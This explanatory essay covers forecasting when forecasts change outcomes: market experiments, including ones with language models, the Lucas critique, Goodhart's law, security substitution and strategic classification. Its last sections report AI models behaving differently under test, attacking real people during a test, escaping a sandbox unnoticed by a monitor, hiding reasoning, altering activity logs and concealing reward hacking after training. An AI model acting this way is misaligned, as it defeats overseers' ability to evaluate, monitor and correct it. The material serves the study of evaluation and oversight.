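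Markets can be more stable when people forecast further ahead. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues studied a market in which looking further ahead weakens the effect of expectations on today's price. Their theory predicts that prices vary more when people forecast over short horizons, and their experiment supported this. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far ahead people are looking and how strongly their expectations affect the current price.

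Some bubbles are consistent with perfect forecasting. If everyone in the 2008 market expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5% a round, it will, because the rising price makes up for the low dividend. The market therefore has many price paths on which forecasts come true, instead of one. But in four of the five bubbles with human forecasters, the gap grew significantly faster than 5% a round, so people were probably extrapolating a trend.

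### Language models as participants

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later repeated both Amsterdam experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the participants. Both models followed trends under positive feedback and mostly ignored them under negative feedback, as people did. In the negative-feedback market, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to settle and GPT-3.5 took about 25, compared with about 10 for people.

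In the positive market, GPT-3.5 produced large swings that were slower than the human ones, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. The models' forecasting rules varied less than people's. GPT-4 settled when it was given its own reasoning from the last three rounds, but not when it was given reasoning from only one round.

The boom in one GPT-3.5 market began to reverse when a single agent cut its forecast by 2.5 euros. That agent's written reasoning still predicted a further rise, so an outsider who read the agents' reasoning would have missed the reversal. Random variation in the model's output seems to have stopped the boom.

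Saxena and colleagues tested 15 newer models in the 2008 bubble experiment, with six copies of one model in each market. Five models produced bubbles. Seven did not, but most of their forecasts were biased. The other three (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash) stayed at or very near 60. The table compares people with some of the models.

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
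|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | – | – |

Qwen3-14B behaved most like people overall, though its bubbles grew faster and collapsed more slowly than theirs. It stopped producing bubbles when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model has to be capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend, but not so capable that it works out the fundamental value and sticks to it.

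The best models may have avoided bubbles partly because they remembered the experiment. Gemini-3-Flash recognised it and sometimes cited the price equation, which nobody had given it. GPT-5 Mini could also identify the experiment when asked. Neither model reproduced the bubbles seen with human participants, but a model that remembers the right answer to a famous experiment might behave differently in a market where nobody knows the fundamental value.

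Whether the models produced bubbles also depended on which other models were in the market. Saxena and colleagues filled a market with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, some after 25 quiet rounds. The runs differed only in the random numbers used to generate the models' answers, so a forecaster could not have known what to expect from testing each model alone.

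In another set of markets, one advanced model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash, joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, lost money and switched to following the trend. Switching was sensible because a lone forecaster of 60 in a rising market is wrong every round. GPT-5 Mini blended the two approaches at first, and its presence slowed the bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents beside it, but it made the bubbles sharper, which shows that a better forecaster can make a market less stable.

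Other experiments found more stable behavior. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models that traded an asset with one another usually kept its price near the fundamental value. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding and found that models relied more than people on private information. They conclude that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. The tasks differ, however, and the mixed markets show that the outcome can depend heavily on which models take part.

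Bubbles form only when people or models make similar errors, and models from different companies often make similar errors. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked GPT-4o to rank shares by their likely return over the next week. Like people, it favoured recent winners, although winners in these data tended to fall back. Forecasts for the whole market from ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude had a correlation of 0.78. Averaging them would remove little of the error they shared.

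The forecast horizon seems to matter for language models too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) had models forecast a simulated series that did not react to their forecasts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational forecasts one step ahead, but their longer-range forecasts showed human-like biases.

*AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026), an opinion article, predicts that small investors who rely on similar chatbots will make the same mistakes at the same time and push prices too far. The laboratory results make this plausible, but they cannot show how much of the trading in a real market follows chatbot advice, or whether other traders would offset it.

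### Soros's theory of reflexivity

The investor George Soros has argued since 1987 that economists neglect feedback of this kind. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the claims that people's views of the world are always partly wrong, which he calls fallibility, and that these views change the world through people's actions, which he calls reflexivity. Thinking therefore serves both to understand the world (its cognitive function) and to change it (its manipulative function). When both functions operate at once, the facts no longer provide an independent check on people's views. For example, telling someone "I love you" can change how both people feel, and so whether the statement is true.

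In terms of the response function, the cognitive function is the attempt to choose a forecast p that matches the outcome, and the manipulative function is the effect of p on the outcome R(p). Soros also uses the terms negative and positive feedback in a different sense, where negative feedback brings people's views and the facts closer together and positive feedback drives them apart.

Soros's distinction therefore depends on whether errors shrink or grow, not on whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the outcome. If everyone in the Amsterdam asset market forecast the last price, the price would move slowly towards 60. Soros would call this negative feedback, even though higher forecasts raise the price. In the importers' market, higher forecasts lower the price, but trend-followers produce ever larger errors, so he would call the feedback positive.

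In the laboratory markets, the dividend is fixed, so the fundamental value stays at 60 whatever people believe. Soros argues that in real markets a mistaken price can change the fundamental value itself, for example when a company sells new shares at an inflated price.

Suppose a company has 100 shares that each earn $3 a year, and investors want a 5% return, so each share is worth $60. Enthusiasm drives the price to $120. The company sells 50 new shares for $6,000 and invests the money at 5%, which brings in another $300 a year. It now earns $600 on 150 shares, or $4 each, and a share is worth $80. The enthusiasts were wrong, but they raised each share's fundamental value by a third, at the expense of whoever bought the new shares.

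This effect makes the response function steeper. In the 2008 market, a forecast one unit higher raises the price by 0.95. If the higher forecast also raised the dividend by 0.05, the price would rise by a full unit, and every forecast would come true. There would no longer be a single fundamental value, so nothing would pull the price back towards 60.

Critics often complain that Soros's theory of reflexivity is too loose to test. Soros says markets provide a test, and that his theory explains and predicts events better than the efficient market hypothesis. He cites the 2008 financial crisis, which he says the theory helped him anticipate. But he also says no theory of human affairs can be expected to give definite predictions, because future events depend on decisions people have yet to make.

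The complaint is fair when applied to the general theory. Any price history fits a theory that allows views and facts to either converge or diverge without predicting which. Soros's success as an investor does not settle the matter, since he could have profited from skills unrelated to the theory.

More specific versions of the idea that expectations feed on each other can be tested. Heemeijer and colleagues compared two markets that differed only in the sign of the feedback. Rational expectations implies that prices in both should stay near 60 once people have learned, but prices in the positive-feedback groups mostly did not. If they had settled as quickly as in the negative-feedback groups, that would have counted against the idea.

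Beinhocker replies to Soros that a scientific regularity doesn't have to be timeless. The laws of chemistry did not apply until atoms had formed, and economists can test patterns that hold only for a period. Frydman and Goldberg (2013) similarly argue in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* that mathematical models can allow for the fallibility Soros describes while economics remains an empirical science.

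Laboratory experiments with a fixed dividend cannot test Soros's claim about fundamental values. To test it, researchers would have to find companies whose shares became overpriced for reasons unrelated to their business, and measure how much the overpricing raised their later earnings per share.

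## When does a base rate stop being a guide?

Trend-followers in the Amsterdam markets assumed that the next price change would resemble the last one. A forecaster who uses a base rate similarly assumes that the next case will resemble a whole class of past cases. If she gives next New Year's Day a 30% chance of rain because it rained on 9 of the last 30, she treats that day as exchangeable with the earlier ones. This means she considers every order of the same wet and dry days equally likely, so knowing the order would not change her estimate. If all nine wet days fell in the last twelve years and she thinks this matters, the days are not exchangeable for her, and she should forecast more than 30%.

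Cases can be exchangeable even if they differ. Every New Year's Day has its own winds and air pressure, but a forecaster who knows nothing about them cannot tell the coming day apart from the others. Exchangeability fails when she learns something that sets the new case apart. In a reactive system, the difference may be that people have changed what they do, sometimes because someone acted on the base rate.

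### A guarded gate

Suppose a warehouse has a front gate and a back door. A guard has stood at the gate for five years, and in that time burglars have broken in once through the gate and ten times through the door. The base rates are 0.2 break-ins a year at the gate and 2 at the door, so the owner concludes that the gate is safe and moves the guard to the door. If the burglars mostly use whichever entrance is unguarded, over the next five years there will be about one break-in at the door and ten at the gate, which is ten times the gate's base rate.

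The rate of 0.2 was accurate while the gate was guarded, and it could have stayed accurate if the guard had stayed. But the rate was low because of the guard, so it was not a guide to what would happen without one. The gate's ten yearly figures are not exchangeable, because it matters whether a figure comes from before or after the guard moved.

The burglars' beliefs matter as well as the guard's position. In the first weeks after the move, burglars who still expect a guard at the gate will stay away, so the old base rate will seem to hold. An owner who checks after a month might conclude that the gate never needed a guard.

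### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem when they used statistical models to advise governments. In 1976, Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is government policy and ε is a random shock. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. To compare policies, economists kept θ fixed and ran the model with different values of x.

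Lucas objected that θ describes people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A household that expects a tax cut to last will spend more of it than one that expects the cut to end next year. A relation estimated under one policy therefore reflects people's expectations of that policy. θ depends on λ, the rule the government follows, so a new rule changes both x and θ.

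The best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in British data going back to 1861 and found that unemployment tended to be low when wages were rising fast. By the 1970s, the main forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

Lucas showed how the data could display this trade-off even if no government could exploit it for long. In his model, suppliers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they can't tell whether customers want more of their product, which would justify producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. They assume that it is partly the former and produce somewhat more. For the economy as a whole,

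output above trend = b × s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where s is the share of an unexpected price rise that suppliers attribute to demand for their own product, and b is how strongly they respond to that share.

Suppose b = 1, s = 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above trend and more people have jobs. In years when it is zero, output is 1% below trend. An economist who plots these years will find a stable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4% every year, suppliers come to expect 4%, and output and employment return to trend while inflation stays higher.

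The slope can change too. In the model, s is the variance of relative prices divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the general price level. If the two variances are equal, s is 0.5. If erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, s falls to 0.25, because suppliers learn that a price rise usually means inflation, so each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half as much as before. Lucas noted that estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of 1970s inflation, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

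Ignoring expectations can cause a large error. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent when they estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implies. Slower adjustment by firms would probably reduce this ratio.

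Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and would improve, and that his objection only occasionally mattered for them. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains that the models could forecast reliably as long as policy stayed the same as in the data they were built on. Lucas also thought economists could forecast the effects of a new policy if the government followed a stable rule that the public understood, because economists would then know what people expected.

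### How large is the effect?

The US Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates in October 1979, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. If the Lucas critique matters in practice, models that predict inflation and output from their own past values should have become unreliable around then.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested such a backward-looking model on American data from 1966 to 1997. They split the data at known dates of policy change and found no significant difference in the model's coefficients. The forward-looking models that economists had developed in response to Lucas, which explicitly include people's expectations, fitted the data worse and failed the same tests. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance, they found moderate instability in the backward-looking model, most strongly in 1983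 (p = 0.019).

A model can look stable even if Lucas was right about how people behave. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch 2002; journal version 2005) simulated economies in which people look ahead rationally, so the critique holds by design. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one interest-rate rule and 120 under another, with rule changes based on estimates of how American policy had changed. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model and tested whether its coefficients differed between the two halves.

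The test would show a change in about 5% of samples even if nothing had changed. Across the policy rules and forward-looking economies, it typically showed one in about 6% of samples, and never in more than 16%. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest figure was 45%. The test often missed the change because the coefficients had moved only slightly, which also kept the backward-looking model fairly accurate. Rudebusch warns that such a model could still be unsuitable for judging policies outside past experience.

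Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the usual tests miss changes for another reason. The tests assume that a model's random errors are equally large before and after a policy change, but the change can also make the economy less volatile. In their simulations, the standard test found the instability in the output and inflation equations at most 10% of the time, and a corrected test found it about five times as often. On American data from 1960 to 2005, the corrected test found breaks in both equations and in the interest-rate equation, while the standard test found none for output or inflation.

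Those breaks came in the early 1980s, as the critique would predict, but anything else that changed the American economy at that time could have caused them. The correction also helped much less in simulations with a milder policy change. The critique seems to be right, but it may make little difference to a forecast for the next quarter if the policy change is moderate. None of these tests supports using old data to predict the effect of something nobody has tried, such as removing a guard who has always been there.

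### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, made a related observation in 1975. Central banks hoped to control inflation by targeting the amount of money in the economy, because the two had moved together. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, whichever measure of money they chose soon lost its relation to incomes or inflation. Goodhart's law, in its original form, says that any stable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (Goodhart 2006, abstract).

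Suppose bank deposits and spending have always grown at the same rate, currently 10% a year, and the central bank tries to slow spending by limiting deposit growth to 5%. Banks may respond by moving customers into accounts that the official measure leaves out. Measured deposits then grow by 5% while spending still grows by 10%, so the central bank can no longer use deposit growth to estimate spending growth.

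Goodhart's law applies when someone tries to use a statistical relation for control, while the Lucas critique applies to any relation that depends on what people expect of policy, even if nobody is using it for control. In the tax credit example, the estimate fails because firms expect the credit to end, although no official is trying to control a statistic. Lucas also explains why a relation changes, which Goodhart's law does not, so economists can predict the change by modelling expectations. The Phillips curve illustrates both ideas, because governments tried to use inflation to control unemployment and the relation shifted as people came to expect the inflation.

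### Metal detectors at airports

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before then, there were more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that the number fell at once by almost 11 a quarter, and that the drop lasted.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a model in which the number of attacks of one kind can depend on past numbers of the others. As Sandler reports, they associated the detectors with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Terrorists who wanted hostages could still take them in buildings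 or kidnap them in the street. But Enders and Sandler also found fewer diplomatic incidents after the detectors arrived, so some kinds of attack fell together.

Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed five studies and found that tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings in each period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, according to a summary on the US government site CrimeSolutions. The change in the total was not statistically significant.

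The evidence for substitution is good but not conclusive. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they don't confirm one another independently. International terrorism was also growing, from about 290 incidents a year in 1968–72 to 400 in 1973–77, based on Sandler's figures. Some of the extra kidnappings and assassinations might have happened without the detectors, and the studies had no comparison group of terrorists who faced no new security. Embassies do provide a second example. After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the secured compounds increased.

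### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Any new case belongs to many reference classes. The warehouse gate is a front gate and, until the guard moves, also a guarded entrance. When he leaves, the rate for guarded entrances stops applying, even though the gate itself hasn't changed. A forecaster should therefore choose past cases that resemble the new one in whatever the burglars respond to, including the defences in place, what the burglars know about them and what else they could rob.

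Similarly, the low rate of hijackings after 1973 comes from airports that screen passengers, so it is not evidence that an airport could safely stop screening. Enders and Sandler's estimate implies that airport security also affected assassinations, but a forecaster who predicted assassinations only from past ones would have had no reason to consider airport security.

Matching on more conditions leaves fewer cases. If the forecaster considers only guarded gates in the same town, with burglars who know the guard's hours, she may be left with three examples, too few for a useful rate. She has to balance the risk of having too few cases against the risk of including many from conditions that no longer apply.

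### Base rates that hold up better

One solution is to widen the class to include the substitutes. The warehouse had 2.2 break-ins a year both before and after the guard moved, so the total was a good guide even though the rate for each entrance was not. Similarly, the switch away from hijacking would have caused less error in a forecast of all terrorist attacks in 1973 than in a forecast of hijackings alone.

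The owner can't use a stable total to decide which entrance to guard. The total also doesn't measure harm, because the substitutes may be more or less harmful than what they replace. International terrorist incidents fell from 426 in 2000 to 348 in 2001, but deaths rose from 405 to 3,572, mostly because of the attacks of 11 September. The total can also change. Sandler expects policies that reduce terrorists' resources to lower attacks of every kind, and some burglars will give up if both entrances have guards. The forecaster also has to know the substitutes in advance, which is difficult when attackers invent new ones. After metal detectors arrived, terrorists replaced metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid.

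Another solution is to give recent cases more weight. Lucas described economic forecasters who did this by adjusting their models whenever recent predictions had been too high or too low. Suppose there were 16 hijackings a quarter for five years, then 5 a quarter for one year. The plain average is about 14 a quarter. If each quarter counts 70% as much as the one after it, the estimate is about 7.6, much closer to the new rate.

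This works only after the change has begun to show in the data, so it would not have helped in the first quarter of 1973. It also makes the estimate noisier. With these weights, the average is about as reliable as a plain average of six quarters, which is very little data for a rare event. Lucas pointed out that the method gives almost no information about the distant future, because if the rate can keep drifting, the uncertainty grows without limit.

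Recent data can also mislead when attackers change only their timing. Sandler says terrorists may respond to a military raid by bringing forward planned attacks, then pause while they replace the resources they used. A forecaster who relies on the latest quarters will expect too many attacks after the surge and too few after the lull.

A forecaster can also collect base rates of adaptation itself, such as how long earlier countermeasures worked. Sandler's survey gives several examples. After Israeli raids on Palestinian bases, terrorism fell but returned to its old average within three quarters. After the American raid on Libya in 1986, terrorism rose at first, then returned to its old level within months. Tougher American laws in 1984 and several United Nations agreements had no detectable effect. The metal detectors reduced hijackings for years. A forecaster asked about a new raid could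 therefore assume at first that any benefit will be gone within a year, and that the benefit of a physical barrier will last much longer, while watching for attacks elsewhere. In finance, the decline in the returns on published anomalies gives a similar starting point for a newly published one.

These rates rest on few cases. The Israeli study examined raids after three major incidents, and the Libyan example is a single raid. The past cases also have to be exchangeable with the next one, and they may not be if adversaries get faster at adapting. Sandler notes that news reports of one group's innovation let other groups copy it quickly, so a countermeasure that would once have worked for years might now fail much sooner.

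## How does software adapt to being predicted?

The countermeasures in Sandler's survey lasted from a few months to several years. Countermeasures in software can fail much sooner, because a spammer can edit a blocked message and resend it within minutes. In spam, fraud and malware, people do the adapting, using software as a tool. But some AI models behave differently when they appear to be under test, without anyone changing them.

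### Getting past a spam filter

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It uses the words in a message to forecast whether the recipient would call the message spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer.

A spam filter can learn from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. Suppose "prize" adds 3 points, "free" adds 2 and "meeting" subtracts 2, and the filter blocks any message that scores 4 or more. A message offering a free prize scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", the score drops to 3 and the message gets through. But a message padded with irrelevant words wins fewer customers, so the spammer looks for the changes that bring the score below 4 while losing the fewest customers.

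Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates such disguises. It checks whether a spammer could easily have produced each message by altering one that the original filter would have blocked. A message containing "free", "prize" and "meeting" now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would contain those words. In their experiments, this filter did much better against disguised spam than an ordinary filter.

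The filter's calculation depends on how much each change to a message would burden the spammer, which a real mail company can only estimate. The game also assumes that the spammer responds to the original filter, unaware that it has changed. A real spammer would notice and try something else, so the calculation covers only one move in a longer contest. The improved filter may also block legitimate mail, such as a colleague's message about a free prize draw at a meeting.

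### The lender's cut-off

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied the general problem in *Strategic Classification*. In their game, a "jury" first publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if the jury accepts a person with features x and 0 if it doesn't. A "contestant" whose true features are x can present different features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). She chooses x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 1 to her, so she will make a change only if it gets her accepted and costs less than 1. The jury sees x′, her features after any change, but wants to accept the people who deserve it on their true features.

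Suppose a lender approves applicants with credit scores above 600. A loan is worth $100 to each applicant. She can raise her score for $1 a point, but this makes her no more likely to repay. For example, she might borrow from a relative to pay off her credit card for the week when the lender checks. Nobody will spend more than the loan is worth, so nobody adds more than 100 points. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 400 to 800.

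| Cut-off | Do applicants raise their scores? | Approved | Approved with a true score below 600 | Spent on raising scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | No | 500 | 0 | $0 |
| 600 | Yes | 750 | 250 | $12,500 |
| 700 | Yes | 500 | 0 | $12,500 |

At a cut-off of 600, the 250 applicants with true scores between 500 and 600 spend an average of $50 and get loans the lender didn't mean to give. Raising the cut-off to 700 excludes them again. Everyone with a true score above 600 can still reach 700, so the lender approves the same 500 people as before anyone adapted.

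Creditworthy applicants are now worse off. A woman with a true score of 650 used to qualify without doing anything, but now has to spend $50 to appear to have a score of 700. If she thinks the trick is dishonest, or has never heard of it, the lender turns her down. If one in five of the 250 applicants with true scores between 600 and 700 don't use the trick, 50 people who would have repaid are denied loans. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues proved more generally that when a lender gains by making its rule harder to game, qualified applicants have to spend more to get accepted.

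The example also depends on everyone being able to add the same 100 points. If only applicants with rich relatives can do it, no single cut-off restores the old selection. At 700, the lender accepts an applicant with rich relatives and a true score of 650 but refuses one with the same score who lacks such relatives. At 600, it accepts some applicants with rich relatives who don't qualify on their true scores.

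Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a fairly broad class of cost functions, a computer can quickly find a rule that accounts for gaming and comes close to the best possible accuracy. For arbitrary cost functions, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. In either case, the jury has to know the cost function, just as Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the response function.

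Gaming a credit score is a small-scale case of Goodhart's law, but some responses to a classifier are real improvements. An applicant who pays off her card for good raises her score and also becomes more likely to repay a loan. Scores rise in both cases, so the lender has to wait for the repayments to tell gaming from improvement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a machine-learning prediction can change a person's features, the outcome or both, whereas the 1954 theorems dealt only with outcomes.

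### How fast malware detectors go out of date

Malware detectors face the same problem as spam filters, with higher stakes. Researchers usually grade them by the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious programs a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches 66 of 100 malicious apps but also flags 7 harmless ones scores about 0.76.

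Published scores for Android malware detectors reached 0.99, but in 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues showed that many of these results came from tests that mixed old and new apps at random, so the detectors had trained on apps as recent as the ones they judged. That is impossible in real use. In 2023, Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner trained a detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

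The fall in accuracy reflects both ordinary drift and adaptation to detectors in general. Malware writers had never seen this detector, since the researchers tested it afterwards on stored apps. They were trying to get past other detectors, which may look for similar signs, and harmless apps were changing too. A detector that attackers can test their programs against might lose accuracy even faster.

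Regular retraining slows the decline. Chen, Ding and Wagner had their detector pick the new apps that would be most useful for an analyst to label, then retrained it on them. It missed about 9% of malicious apps, compared with 14% for the best earlier method. But if each new detector prompts new malware, retraining doesn't guarantee that the errors will stabilize.

### A safety test is a forecast

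Before releasing an AI model, a developer puts it in situations where it could do harm, for instance by deceiving a user, and counts how often it does. The developer uses the result as a base rate for how the model will behave with customers. This works only if the tests are exchangeable with real use. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, its test record is a poor guide to real use, just as the warehouse gate's record from the years when it had a guard is a poor guide to the years without one.

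The resulting error can be large. Suppose one model misbehaves in 25% of the tempting situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of them (25% of the remaining 4%). A second model that misbehaves in 1% of tempting situations, however it classifies them, will get the same test result. But if the first model classifies all real use as real, it will misbehave 25 times as often as the second once customers have them.

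Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how this problem has grown at Anthropic. The company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. This made it hard to tell whether the model was aligned (behaving as its developers intended) or only behaved well when it seemed to be watched. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the behaviour wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when someone is watching. That may be true, but the reason for the difference doesn't change how wrong the forecast is.

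### What a 96% recognition rate leaves open

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the same figure.

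This is a very high rate, but it doesn't show that the model behaved any differently as a result. A model could consider the possibility that it is being tested every time without believing it or changing what it does. The rate also covers only tests. If the model has the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary work, the suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from use, and the tests could still forecast its behaviour well. A forecaster needs to know how often the model is suspicious in each setting and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

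Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company audited transcripts of its models in test situations. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

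The gap between 96% and 43% is partly because the two organisations used different scenarios and measured different things, and considering a possibility is easier than acting on it. Neither figure measures whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema makes this complaint about Anthropic's report and distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may notice tests but should behave consistently anyway. A model that did this perfectly could still be easy to forecast even if it recognised every test.

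A model can behave worse, as well as better, when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. If a model attacks because it believes its targets aren't real, its test results could overstate the harm it would do in ordinary use.

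However, the talk of simulation may have been more an excuse than a cause, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. In the original incident, the model wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems sensible given how unreliable that reasoning is.

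Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether to credit better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. How often each model recognised the test can't settle this, because a model could have become both better behaved and better at recognising tests. As with election forecasts and turnout, researchers would need a model's suspicion that it is being tested to vary for reasons unrelated to its temptation to misbehave. They could then compare the same model's behaviour in situations that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

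### Watching a model while it works

Besides forecasting a model's behavior before release, developers can run a monitor, usually a second AI model, that reviews the first model's actions and written reasoning and raises an alarm before harm occurs. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call a system monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

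In one experiment, the institute had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure for an unreleased model code-named DERWENT was 32%.

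The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. For every 100 runs, about 36 were real attempts and about 16 succeeded unnoticed. The institute also tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment measures what the model could do when asked, so it is poor evidence of how often the model would try on its own.

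A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect more if the model writes out the steps that matter, but this is also becoming less certain. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave topics out without being told to.

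When OpenAI researchers told AI agents in tests that a monitor was watching, the agents wrote noticeably less reasoning. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, announcing the monitor makes its forecast public, and a monitor that agents don't know about may have more reasoning to examine. But such a monitor would be hard to keep secret for long, because developers publish their monitoring methods and later models can learn about them from that text.

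OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning about it remained readable. The evaluation group METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

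### A penalty that changed the wording

A model's reasoning can also become less informative because of how developers train it, even if the model never recognises that anyone is reading it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised reward hacking, which is taking shortcuts to earn a high score without properly doing the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

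Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% is the drop in how often words associated with shortcuts appeared, and signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more common over the same period.

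Suppose those signs track the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start of training and 126 by the end. The number that got some mention in its reasoning fell by only about a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A forecaster who judged the model by the wording of its reasoning would have reported a large improvement even though the problem had grown.

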